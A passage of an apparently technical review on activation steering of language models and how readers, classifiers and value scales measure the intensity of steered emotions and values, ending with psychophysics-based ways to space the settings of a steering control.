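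The slopes also differed between foundations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a given coefficient raised the care score about six times as much as the authority score, at the layers chosen for each. If a control used the same numbered settings for both values, each step would therefore change the care score much more than the authority score, at least on this questionnaire.

A less successful attempt suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of vector and layer. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) made each vector from a single pair of contrasting sentences and added it at layer 15 in every model. In Google's Gemma 4, a coefficient of 5 raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. If the effect were linear, a coefficient of −5 would have lowered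 loyalty by 5.7 points, but the score rose by 1.0. In two Qwen models, the scores for all five foundations became almost identical.

Neither study had readers rate the tone of text. A model that gives higher ratings to questions about care might also write text that seems to endorse care more strongly, but this has not been tested. The vectors in the larger study came from descriptions of people violating each foundation, so they may capture the topic of care as well as support for it.

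### A theory that predicts an S-shaped curve

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, worked out mathematically what the coefficient should do. Their simplified model treats a concept as a set of words. Each possible next word z has a number M(z), which is higher the more likely the word is after texts that have the target quality than after texts that lack it. Steering with coefficient α multiplies the word's probability by

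e^(αM(z))

and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In the simple case where all joyful words share one value of M and all other words share a lower one, each step in the coefficient multiplies the odds of a joyful word by the same factor. In this table the factor is 3, and the odds start at 1 to 81.

| Coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
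| Chance of a joyful word | 1.2% | 3.6% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96.4% | 98.8% |

The first and last steps each add 2.4 percentage points, while the middle steps add 25 each. The curve is almost straight between coefficients of 3 and 5, so the roughly linear questionnaire scores are compatible with the theory. In the general result, words within a concept can have different values of M, which can stretch or squeeze parts of the S-shaped curve.

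The theory also predicts that most words become more likely as the coefficient rises, reach a peak and then become less likely, while a few keep rising until they crowd out the rest. In real models, a large enough coefficient makes the output independent of the prompt. With an extremely strong push toward joy, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and for small coefficients this damage grows with the square of the coefficient.

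Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven language models. To plot concept strength, they generated 384 completions at each coefficient and had another language model judge whether each contained the target concept. The proportion of "yes" answers mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next word and the text became incoherent.

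These results measure how often a concept appears, not how strongly a text expresses it. If half the completions are ecstatic and half are neutral, the proportion is 50%, even though no completion is mildly joyful. An S-shaped curve of these proportions therefore can't show how readers perceive intensity.

### 190 readers and six emotions

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center steered a version of Llama 3 toward anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and asked readers about intensity. They derived the vectors from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments and added them at every layer, with eight coefficients from 0 to 0.35. They stopped at 0.35 because stronger steering often badly degraded the text in preliminary tests.

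The model responded to 19 prompts, such as "Compare the quality of coffee and tea". For each prompt it wrote one text per emotion and coefficient, although the six texts at a coefficient of 0 were identical. Ten people per prompt, 190 in total, read all 48 texts for that prompt in random order. All the readers were native English speakers who had passed a short test of recognising emotions in text. They rated how strongly each text conveyed each of the six emotions, and how comprehensible it was, on scales from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1.

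The table shows the average rating of the emotion that the researchers were steering toward.

| Coefficient | Disgust | Fear | Sadness | Anger | Joy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0.91 | 2.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.11 | 3.46 |
| 0.10 | 1.32 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 1.97 | 3.57 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 2.17 | 2.30 | 1.63 | 3.81 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 2.53 | 2.92 | 2.34 | 4.11 |
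| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.03 | 3.23 | 2.95 | 4.28 |
| 0.30 | 4.60 | 4.50 | 3.68 | 3.36 | 4.63 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 4.80 | 3.54 | 3.10 | 3.83 |

Ratings of surprise barely changed, from 1.47 at the lowest coefficient to 1.18 at the highest. Readers clearly noticed the steering for the other five emotions, but ratings of anger, sadness and joy peaked at a coefficient of 0.30 rather than at the highest one.

### Straight line, logarithm or S-curve?

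Diallo and colleagues tested whether ratings differed between coefficients but did not compare curves that might fit them. Their average ratings allow a rough comparison. For equal increases in the coefficient, a straight line gives equal gains in rating, a logarithm gives shrinking gains, and an S-curve gives gains that grow and then shrink. The next table groups the coefficient steps to reduce noise, and its last interval is half as wide as the others.

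| Emotion | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.35 | R² of a straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disgust | 0.57 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Fear | 1.44 | 0.24 | 1.97 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Sadness | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.76 | −0.14 | 0.95 |
| Anger | 1.06 | 0.37 | 1.02 | −0.26 | 0.91 |
| Joy | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.52 | −0.80 | 0.65 |

Disgust looks S-shaped, with small gains at both ends and large ones in the middle. Sadness has a weaker version of the same pattern. Joy rises quickly and then slows, as it would under a logarithmic law, but drops at the end. Fear and anger rise, pause and rise again, which fits none of the three.

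The disgust averages also show that a high R² is weak evidence that a relationship is linear. Raising the coefficient by 0.05 adds 0.03 points at one step and 1.33 at another, yet a straight line has an R² of 0.94 and would pass the filter from the study of moral foundations. A logarithmic curve through the seven coefficients above 0 reaches 0.90. (The unsteered texts are left out because the logarithm of 0 is undefined.) For sadness, a logarithmic curve fits the averages at those seven coefficients slightly better than a line does, with an R² of 0.96 against 0.94.

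An S-curve fits the eight average disgust ratings more closely than a straight line does. The curve starts at 0.7, levels off at 4.9 and has its midpoint at a coefficient of 0.18. It comes within 0.2 points of every average, while the best straight line misses one by 0.7. This favours the S-curve, but it has four adjustable numbers to the line's two, so it would fit better even if the bends were accidental.

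The unsteered texts help show how large accidental bends could be, because every reader rated the same text six times, once for each target emotion. The average sadness ratings of these identical texts ranged from 1.12 to 1.35, so differences of about 0.2 can arise without any change in the text. Accidental differences may be even larger if readers remembered and repeated some of their earlier ratings.

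Differences between individual texts add more noise. The model wrote only one text per prompt at each setting, so each average in the table depends on 19 texts. The average anger rating drops from 1.97 to 1.63 between coefficients of 0.10 and 0.15, most likely because the model happened to write a few angrier texts at 0.10. Generating several texts per prompt at each setting would reduce this noise, but recruiting more readers would not.

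The surrounding texts probably don't explain the flat start of the disgust curve. Most of the 48 texts each person read contained little disgust, and range-frequency theory predicts that people spread out their ratings where items cluster. That would make the curve steeper at the low end.

### What the averages may hide

In this study, smooth averages could hide sudden jumps that happen at different settings for different prompts and readers. For example, a business review might start to sound disgusted at a setting of 0.10, and a fairy tale only at 0.25. The theory of steering strength gives a reason to expect this, because the coefficient at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt.

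The spread of the ratings suggests that something like this happened. At a coefficient of 0.20, disgust averaged 3.21 with a standard deviation of 2.76. Ratings spread evenly over the whole scale from 0 to 7 would have a standard deviation of only about 2.0. If half the ratings were 0.5 and half were 6, the average and standard deviation would be almost exactly those reported. Many ratings must therefore have been near the ends of the scale, and fairly few people can have rated a text as moderately disgusted, at about 3. The summary figures can't show whether the texts differed or readers disagreed about the same text.

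Individual readers disagreed considerably. Diallo and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the texts. For single readers it was 0.43 for disgust, 0.42 for joy, 0.36 for fear, 0.33 for anger, 0.24 for sadness and 0.05 for surprise. The abstract reports values from 0.71 to 0.87, but these are for the average of ten readers and leave out surprise, for which the ten-reader value was 0.28. Averages of ten are much more reliable because individual quirks cancel out. The single-reader values are more relevant to someone using a tone control, since that person reads alone.

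The abstract reports effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear in a sentence about steering strength, but both figures measure the effect of the target emotion. They are values of partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. They show, for example, that texts steered toward disgust conveyed more disgust than texts steered toward other emotions, averaged over all eight coefficients. The effects of steering strength were smaller.

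| Rating | Effect of target emotion | Effect of steering strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disgust | 0.616 | 0.291 |
| Joy | 0.618 | 0.223 |
| Fear | 0.540 | 0.113 |
| Anger | 0.461 | 0.097 |
| Sadness | 0.396 | 0.068 |
| Surprise | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.346 | 0.488 |

Each figure for steering strength describes how a rating changed with the coefficient across all six targets, so it doesn't measure the rises in the table of averages either. The 0.291 for disgust includes texts steered toward joy, where steering lowered disgust ratings, so it probably understates the effect of steering toward disgust itself. Comprehensibility has the largest figure in the column partly because strong steering tended to lower it whatever the target.

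### When the text stops making sense

Comprehensibility ratings stayed almost constant up to a steering coefficient of about 0.15 and then declined. For texts steered toward disgust, they averaged 5.83 without steering, 5.70 at 0.15, 4.66 at 0.25 and 2.77 at 0.35. Ratings for texts steered toward anger and fear stayed higher but also fell, to about 4.1. The decline got faster as the coefficient rose. The theory predicts a similar pattern for the damage to a model's predictions, although that is a different measure from readers' sense of clarity.

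Diallo and colleagues recommend moderate steering of about 0.15, which strengthens emotions while keeping text clear. But at that strength, disgust had reached only 30% of its total rise, and fear about a third. A developer who stopped at 0.15 would miss most of the change that readers noticed, including nearly all of the S-shaped curve for disgust.

The loss of clarity also makes the top of the disgust curve hard to interpret. Between the 0.25 and 0.35 settings, disgust ratings rose by only 0.32 points while comprehensibility fell by 1.89. Readers may have become less sensitive to additional disgust, avoided the top of the scale, or been unable to find more disgust in a text they could hardly follow. Lost clarity does not explain the 0.80-point drop in joy ratings at the highest setting, because the joy texts became only slightly less clear there.

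Steering also changed what the texts described. When asked for a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about bacon, board games and a spaghetti dinner. Steered toward anger at 0.20, it described children who wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones. Steered toward joy at 0.30, it described a family trip to the park. Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said rather than what is said, but their readers were responding to both. A similar study of honesty would need to check that the answers describe the same situation at every setting.

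One steering coefficient can also affect several emotions. When the researchers steered toward anger, the anger rating rose from 0.91 to 3.10 and the disgust rating from 0.70 to 2.68. Steering toward honesty might likewise make answers sound harsher, and readers asked only about honesty could rate the harsher answers as more supportive of honesty.

### Where a classifier and readers part ways

Diallo and colleagues also scored the texts with a classifier, a program that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of emotions. As the coefficient increased, the classifier's probabilities for disgust, fear and joy rose from 0.1–0.2 to 0.9–1.0, but readers' average ratings never reached 5 out of 7.

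The difference comes partly from how the classifier works. Its scores are the probabilities that each label is right, so a mildly fearful text can score 0.95 for fear, and a more frightening one can hardly score higher. The probabilities also have to add up to 1, so a higher score for one emotion lowers others, whereas readers can find a text both angry and disgusted. For texts steered toward anger, the classifier's anger score reached only about 0.2, while its disgust score rose above 0.5.

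The classifier's scores nevertheless correlated strongly with readers' averages over the eight coefficients. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two measures that rise with the coefficient will correlate. The coefficient, which contains no information about the text, correlates with readers' averages about as well as the classifier's scores do for four emotions, and much better for anger.

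| Emotion | Classifier and readers | Coefficient and readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disgust | 0.985 | 0.97 |
| Fear | 0.973 | 0.97 |
| Sadness | 0.971 | 0.98 |
| Joy | 0.813 | 0.80 |
| Anger | 0.758 | 0.96 |

A better test would compare texts written at the same coefficient and check whether the classifier gives higher scores to the ones readers find more intense. A high correlation between averages doesn't show that equal steps in the classifier's score look equal to readers.

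### Choosing the stronger of two texts

Readers can also compare steered texts with each other instead of rating them on a scale. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) had five of the researchers read pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose which expressed the target emotion more strongly and which was more fluent. Each rater judged 200 pairs in a comparison of steering methods. In a further experiment, the raters compared texts produced by the same method at different strengths.

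For activation steering, this experiment used coefficients of 2.0, 3.5 and 5.0 when the vector went into two middle layers, and 0.3, 0.45 and 0.55 when it went into all layers. The units are arbitrary, since 0.55 was strong in all layers but would have been weak in only two. With both methods, texts written at higher coefficients won more often. Adding words for low, high or very high emotion to a prompt with examples gave less control over intensity, a limitation that also matters when a prompt is used to set the strength of a value.

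The raters' agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.59 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The raters were members of the research team and expected stronger emotion at higher coefficients. They didn't see the settings in the rating window, but they may have recognised strong steering from typical signs such as awkward or repetitive wording.

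The experiment supports the claim that a higher coefficient produces more noticeable emotion, at least over three settings. It provides much weaker evidence about how far apart raters perceive those settings to be. Thurstone's method could turn the win rates into distances, but three settings would give only two neighbouring gaps to compare. Equal gaps would fit either a straight line or the middle of an S-curve.

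More widely spaced coefficients would show more of the curve, but text quality limits how far apart they can be. In an automated test with vectors in all layers, raising the coefficient from 0.55 to 0.80 increased the share of texts that GPT-4o labelled with the target emotion from 73% to 92%. GPT-4o's fluency score for the texts fell from 4.5 to 2.4 out of 5.

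## A ranked scale of value intensity for model output

Comparing two steered texts shows only which one expresses a value more strongly. To let developers compare texts from different models, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, built a reference scale that scores each text from −10, for strong opposition to a named value, to 10, for strong support. The scale covers 32 values from four theories, including the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which lists broad goals such as benevolence, security and hedonism.

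### When models give the ratings

Kim and colleagues first gave several language models a definition of each Schwartz value and asked them to rate 10,000 texts per value from −10 to 10. One model could rate a text as strongly supportive of a value while another rated it as opposed. Kim and colleagues then had the models rank texts against each other and calculated scores from the rankings. The last two rows of the table use human labels from ValueNet, an existing dataset of short scenarios.

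| Measure | Direct ratings | Scores from rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance between models on the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Gap between the highest and lowest model | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Sign flips (one model positive, another negative) | 48% | 29% |
| Change after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on order | 77.4% | 84.2% |

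The rows measured in points may exaggerate the improvement. Halving every score would cut the variance by three quarters without making the models agree any better. Scores from rankings may well sit nearer the middle of the scale, because the most extreme of the 10,000 texts sets its ends. If the strengths of the texts follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them will score between −5 and 5, while a model that rates texts directly can put any number of them at 9 or 10. The figures for sign and order don't have this problem, but they improved by less, and the 29% rate of sign flips is still high.

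Direct ratings can also be improved without ranking. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found that models' ratings cluster on a few numbers. When Llama-3.3-70B rated the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, it gave most of them a 1 or an 8. Scores from pairwise comparisons matched human judgments better than these ratings did. But an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, worked at least as well as the comparisons. The tests covered political texts, not values, but they suggest that direct ratings do worse partly because they keep only the model's most likely answer.

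### From comparisons to raw strengths

For each value, Kim and colleagues gathered up to 10,000 short texts from existing datasets, with roughly equal numbers for and against the value. They paired each text with 30 others chosen at random, so each appeared in about 60 comparisons, counting those where it was chosen as the opponent. This produced hundreds of thousands of comparisons per value, out of about 50 million possible pairs. They prompted five language models to pick the text in a pair that more strongly supports the value, and to pick an unrelated text over one that opposes it.

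The Plackett–Luce model turns such choices into positions on a line. Each text has a strength θ, and the probability of a complete ranking of k texts is

P = ∏ⱼ exp(θⱼ) / [exp(θⱼ) + exp(θⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(θₖ)]

where θⱼ is the strength of the text in place j, and the product runs from first place to last. The formula fills the places from the top. At each place, a text's chance of coming next is proportional to exp(θ). Suppose three texts have strengths of 2, 1 and 0. The strongest comes first with a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 67%. The middle one then beats the weakest with a probability of 2.72/3.72, or 73%, so the whole order has a probability of 49%. A program searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

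With only two texts, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ_A − θ_B)])

If A is 1 unit stronger than B, A wins 1/(1 + exp(−1)) of the time, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. This two-text version is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to rank chatbots. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts raw units to Elo ratings, at about 174 points per unit, and notes that only differences between ratings have meaning.

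The raw unit is therefore a rate of disagreement between judges, as in Thurstone's paired comparisons, but here the judges are language models. Two gaps that produce equal disagreement could still feel different in size to readers, as with loud and soft tones.

Language models can also be too consistent for this method. If they always ranked the texts in the same order, the program could keep improving the fit by moving the texts further apart, and the final spacing would depend on when it stopped (by default, after at most 50 rounds). In the first round, each win adds about 0.025 to a text's strength and each loss subtracts the same amount, so perfectly consistent judgments would produce strengths that reflect only rank. Real models disagree about close texts, which adds some information about distance. But as with best-worst scaling, the spacing still depends partly on which other texts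 are in the pool.

### Fitting the strengths to a scale from −10 to 10

The raw strengths have no fixed zero or range, so Kim and colleagues rescaled them separately for each value. Their method simplifies to

score = 10 × (θ − mean) / (largest distance of any text from the mean)

This keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. But a score of 0 marks the average text in the pool, which is neutral only if the supporting and opposing texts balance. They also tried two other methods, one that stretches the scores so the lowest is −10 and the highest is 10, and one that uses only each text's rank. Here are all three methods applied to five invented texts.

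| Raw strength | Chosen method | Stretched to both ends | From rank alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| −1 | −3.3 | −7.8 | −6.0 |
| 0 | −1.7 | −5.6 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.0 | −3.3 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The texts are in the same order in every column, but the fourth is neutral, mildly opposed or clearly supportive depending on the method. Kim and colleagues chose their method because it gave the most stable results across models and datasets, which is a sensible reason but unrelated to how readers perceive the gaps between texts.

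Rescaling each value separately also makes scores incomparable between values. Suppose the most extreme text lies 5 raw units from the mean for benevolence and 2.5 for security. One raw unit then becomes 2 points for benevolence and 4 for security, so a 2-point gap means a 73% win rate for benevolence but only 62% for security. An answer that scores 6 for benevolence and 4 for security doesn't necessarily support benevolence more strongly, and Kim and colleagues say the scores hold only within one value.

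A few scores are partly based on human ratings. If at least two of seven language models flagged a text's score as implausible, people reviewed it, and the final score was halfway between the original score and the reviewers' average rating.

The content of the texts is a bigger concern for value tone. "Rescuing people from concentration camps" scores 8.5 for benevolence and "reporting a cheater in college" scores 4.1 for justice, though neither phrase praises anything. Their scores come from the acts they describe, much like those of the neutral descriptions in surveys of crime. A flat report of a heroic rescue could therefore outrank a warm endorsement of a small kindness on this scale.

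### Placing a new text among the anchors

To score a model's answer, Kim and colleagues have Google's Gemma 3 27B rank it with five texts from the database, called anchors, chosen from different parts of the scale. They do this three times. They then keep the anchors at their database scores and find the strength for the answer that makes the three rankings most probable.

This step treats points on the final scale as if they were raw units. That implies that anchors at 0 and 4 are ranked in the wrong order in only 2% of comparisons, however often the models actually confused them when the database was built. The score therefore depends mostly on which anchors the text falls between. Suppose the anchors are at −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and Gemma always places the text between 0 and 4. The formula gives it a strength of 2.0, whether it is barely stronger than the anchor at 0 or almost as strong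 as the one at 4. New anchors in each round narrow the interval, and a final calibration can change the scores but not their order.

The anchors also cap the score, because an answer that ranks above all of them gets the score of the highest anchor. A model could therefore make its condemnation harsher without raising its score. Kim and colleagues report that three rankings give a result within about 1 point of a much longer procedure, so differences smaller than that between single answers are hard to trust.

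### What 25 people checked

The human study had 25 evaluators and three tasks. In one task, evaluators saw a value, its definition and a text, and rated how strongly the text supports or opposes the value, from −10 through 0 (neutral) to 10. Across 2,000 ratings, the database score differed from the human rating by 1.4 points on average. Direct ratings by four language models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points, and the database score was closer to the human rating than theirs on 60% to 79% of the texts.

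Evaluators also chose which of two texts better expresses a value, and 85.3% of their choices matched the scores. The two texts' scores differed by an average of 6.44 points when evaluators agreed with the scores and 2.80 points when they disagreed. These figures follow the paper's table. Its commentary reverses them, but a good ranking should produce the larger gap when evaluators and scores agree. Finally, evaluators sorted texts into six ordered levels of intensity. The scores matched their level 60.8% of the time and were within one level 86.7% of the time. The reported average error of 0.46 levels seems inconsistent with those percentages, which imply an error of more than 0.5.

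All this is good evidence that the scores rank texts in roughly the order people would. The evidence is weaker for texts with close scores, because the pairs in the study averaged about 5.9 points apart, while neighbouring settings on an eleven-step control from −10 to 10 would be 2 points apart.

None of the tasks asked whether two gaps look equal. The direct ratings come closest to testing this, but an average error of 1.4 points leaves room for a strongly bent curve. Suppose that people's ratings of supportive texts follow

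rating = 10 × (score/10)^0.6

and that ratings of opposing texts mirror this below zero.

| Database score | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating if equal gaps look equal | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Rating under the bent curve | 0 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 10 |

Under the bent curve, the first 2.5 points of score add 4.4 points to the rating and the last 2.5 add only 1.6. Yet if the texts are spread evenly over the scale, the average difference between score and rating is 1.25 points, less than the study found. Plotting the average human rating at each score would show whether such a bend exists. Even a straight line would only show that the scores match category ratings, which have distortions of their own. Researchers could test the gaps directly by showing evaluators one pair of texts that score 0 and 3 and another that score 6 and 9, then asking which pair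 differs more in tone.

An average rating can also hide disagreement between readers. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, collected 32,370 judgments from 1,079 people about the values in 5,211 social media posts. People agreed little with each other and even less with an off-the-shelf language model. Everyone thought that a post saying not every disability is visible strongly expressed concern for all people, but they disagreed substantially about whether it expressed humility. A single humility score would therefore be wrong for many readers of that post, however carefully a researcher spaced the scale. When Epstein and colleagues adapted a model to each person using a few of that person's own judgments, people agreed with its predictions more than they agreed with each other.

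### Asking ten models for four levels

Kim and colleagues used the scale to test how well prompts control intensity. They told ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash (all since superseded), to answer as a person who strongly rejects, slightly rejects, slightly values or strongly values something. One of the 500 questions was whether to donate money to charity or spend it on a long-awaited luxury. They labelled the four levels −2, −1, 1 and 2, but those numbers only stand for the words. Even if degree words multiply the intensity of the words they modify, as Cliff proposed, the multiplier for "strongly" need not be twice the multiplier for "slightly".

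The values responded very differently. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism and most of the rights rose with prompts to support them but were hard to lower. Security started so high that it had little room to rise, and it moved mostly downward. Many other values moved both ways.

In another test, the prompt named two narrower or related values instead of the target. For conformity, for example, it named obeying rules and not upsetting others. The table shows the average scores for the target value.

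| Target value | Told to reject it | Told to value it | Told to reject the related values | Told to value the related values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolence | −3.3 | 6.5 | −3.7 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | 4.7 | 7.1 | −1.7 | 7.5 |
| Face (public image) | 5.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Humility | 2.5 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

When the prompt directly asked for someone who rejects conformity, the answers still scored 4.7 in favour of conformity. With the indirect prompt, the score fell to −1.7. The models could therefore write text that scores low on conformity, and the scale could measure it, but the direct instruction didn't produce it.

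The models' training also affects how far they move. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 moved least, especially toward rejecting benevolence and concern for others, while Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved most. When asked to play someone who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, Claude declined the role, Phi-4 played along but suggested splitting the money between the charity and the luxury, and Gemini kept all of it. Refusals became more common as the requested level became more negative, but Phi-4 rarely refused on these values, so equally flat curves can have different causes.

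Gemma 3, one of the ten models tested, produced these scores, so they don't show how human readers perceive the answers. Where the scores stay flat, the answers may not have changed, or they may have changed when the score was already at the top anchor. People could help distinguish these cases by comparing a model's ordinary answer with its "strongly values" answer to the same question. If they reliably pick the second as more supportive while the scores are equal, the metric is missing a difference that people can see. If they can't, someone has to read the answers to check whether the wording changed at all.

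Kim and colleagues also requested several values at once. When two values were similar, asking for more of one than the other mostly shifted the scores as expected. Opposed values interfered with each other. When the prompt asked models to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, the score for one typically fell sharply while the other barely moved or even rose.

When five values were set to levels 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2, the value at level 2 largely determined the result. The values at negative levels mostly weakened without turning into opposition. Scores for different values aren't comparable, so a higher score for one wouldn't prove that it dominated. But the experiment gave the top level to different values in turn, so each value can be compared with itself at different levels. A developer who offers five sliders should therefore expect moving one to change the effect of the others.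 Kim and colleagues acknowledge that exact control often fails for negative levels and combinations.

Changing the activations worked less well than prompting. In Qwen3-32B, steering vectors with coefficients from −10 to 10 shifted some values, but only to a limited extent.

### What other metrics count

Several other recent metrics also use a language model's ratings. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures traits such as sycophancy and humour by the average score, from 0 to 100, that a judge model gives a set of answers. In one model, reaching a score of 60 required a steering strength of 1.22 for evil, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination. The method chooses the strength for a requested score. The resulting scores missed the request by 4.7 to 6.2 points on average, excluding the many requests that the method marked as unreachable. The control is therefore roughly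 linear in the judge's score, but readers might still see the steps from 20 to 40 and from 60 to 80 as unequal.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses six labelled levels, from "not like this concept at all" to "very much like this concept". The scale has no levels for opposition, so an answer that attacks tradition and one that has nothing to do with it can both get the lowest score, 1. The rating model is told to rate the recommendation and reasoning and to ignore mere mentions of the value's name. This prevents empty phrases from raising the score, but it also focuses the rating more on what the answer advises than on how warmly. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) records only direction, with 1 for endorsing a value, 0 for discussing it neutrally and −1 for discouraging it. A mild recommendation to leave a note on a car you have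 dented and a fierce condemnation of driving off would both get a 1 for honesty.

Other metrics measure each value relative to others. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model score each argument in a debate from 0 to 1 on ten values, then divide each score by their sum. An argument that scores 0.8 for security and 0.2 for tradition gets shares of 80% and 20%. So does one that scores 0.08 and 0.02, although it expresses both values much more weakly. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) study conflicts between two values. A judge model scores how well an answer preserves each value from 0 to 100, and the metric is the difference between the two scores. An answer that scores 90 for honesty and 60 for privacy gets a margin of 30, and so does one that scores 40 and 10. Both methods suit questions about balance or priority, but neither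 can show that a text became more intense overall.

Some metrics describe a model instead of a text. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives models dilemmas and counts each choice as a win for one value over another. If a model reports a colleague's exaggerated medical results even though sick children may lose a treatment, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The wins produce an Elo rating for each of 16 values. The calculation resembles that of the intensity database, but the items compared are values, and a model that always puts privacy first may still write about it mildly. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) converts the probabilities of 106 models' answers to 242 questionnaire items into ten numbers per model, one for each Schwartz value.

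The choice of unit can change how strong a steering effect looks. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B toward each of the ten Schwartz values. On a questionnaire with six response options, scores rose linearly with steering strength. At the strength used in their main tests, vectors made from value-related prompts raised the average questionnaire score by 2.44 points, or 49% of the distance between the lowest and highest options. When the model wrote its own answers and GPT-4o scored them from 0 to 10, the same vectors raised the score by 1.12 points, or 11% of the scale. Units don't explain the whole gap, because choosing an option and writing an answer are different tasks. But a developer who relied on the questionnaire would expect a much larger change in the model's writing than GPT-4o's scores showed.

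## Choosing the steps of a steering control

The developer of a steering control has to choose a coefficient for each setting. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that people currently choose steering strengths by ad hoc tuning. A developer could instead collect readers' judgments of texts generated at many coefficients and pick the coefficients that meet a stated goal. There are at least four goals to choose from.

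| Goal | Suits | Assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally detectable steps | Removing settings that readers can't tell apart | Readers' mistakes depend on closeness in tone, not on unclear wording |
| Equal apparent intervals | A slider that people drag | Readers can compare the sizes of two gaps in tone |
| Equal apparent ratios | Claims such as "twice as strong" | Tone has a true zero and readers judge ratios |
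| Fixed verbal levels | A menu with options such as "slightly" and "strongly" | Readers roughly agree on what the words mean |

Suppose the weakest text a control produces has an apparent strength of 10, the strongest has 90, and the developer wants one setting in between. The setting goes at 50 for equal intervals and at 30 for equal ratios. If the two steps should be equally easy to detect, it goes at 50 when readers' impressions vary by the same amount at every strength, but at 30 when the variation grows in proportion to strength. If the setting will be labeled "moderate", it goes at the strength readers are most likely to describe with that word.

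Equal intervals seem the best default for a slider, because people will probably expect the same movement to make the same difference anywhere on it. Equal ratios are the hardest to justify, because people who say "twice as strong" may be judging differences rather than ratios.

### The sone as a precedent

Loudness has a unit built on ratios, the sone. A sound of 1 sone is as loud as a 1,000-hertz tone at 40 decibels, and above that level each additional 10 decibels roughly doubles the loudness.

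| Decibels | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sones | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The doubling follows from Stevens's power law. Ten decibels multiply the energy of a sound by ten, and ten raised to the power 0.3 is almost exactly 2. An engineer can therefore calculate the settings of a volume control without asking listeners again. Five levels equally spaced from 1 to 16 sones require settings of about 40, 62, 71, 76 and 80 decibels.

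Value tone lacks most of what makes a loudness scale possible. A meter can measure sound energy, any laboratory can reproduce the reference tone, and silence provides a zero. Listeners have also matched tones of different pitches for loudness, so engineers can convert a tone of another pitch to the 1,000-hertz standard. A developer could choose a reference text for honesty, but no instrument could check its tone, and a neutral text is not obviously a zero. There is also no table for converting a degree of honesty into an equal degree of loyalty.

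### Comparing two texts

To space settings by just noticeable differences, an experimenter starts from a coefficient of 0 and raises it until readers pick the steered answer as the firmer one 75% of the time. That coefficient is the first step, and the experimenter repeats the search from there to find the next one.

Researchers often use the 75% gap as a unit. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) explains that at a gap of two units, 91% of choices favor the same item. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) shows that larger gaps are hard to measure directly, especially with few observers. If two texts are two units apart, five readers will all choose the same one 63% of the time, but 30 readers will only 6% of the time.

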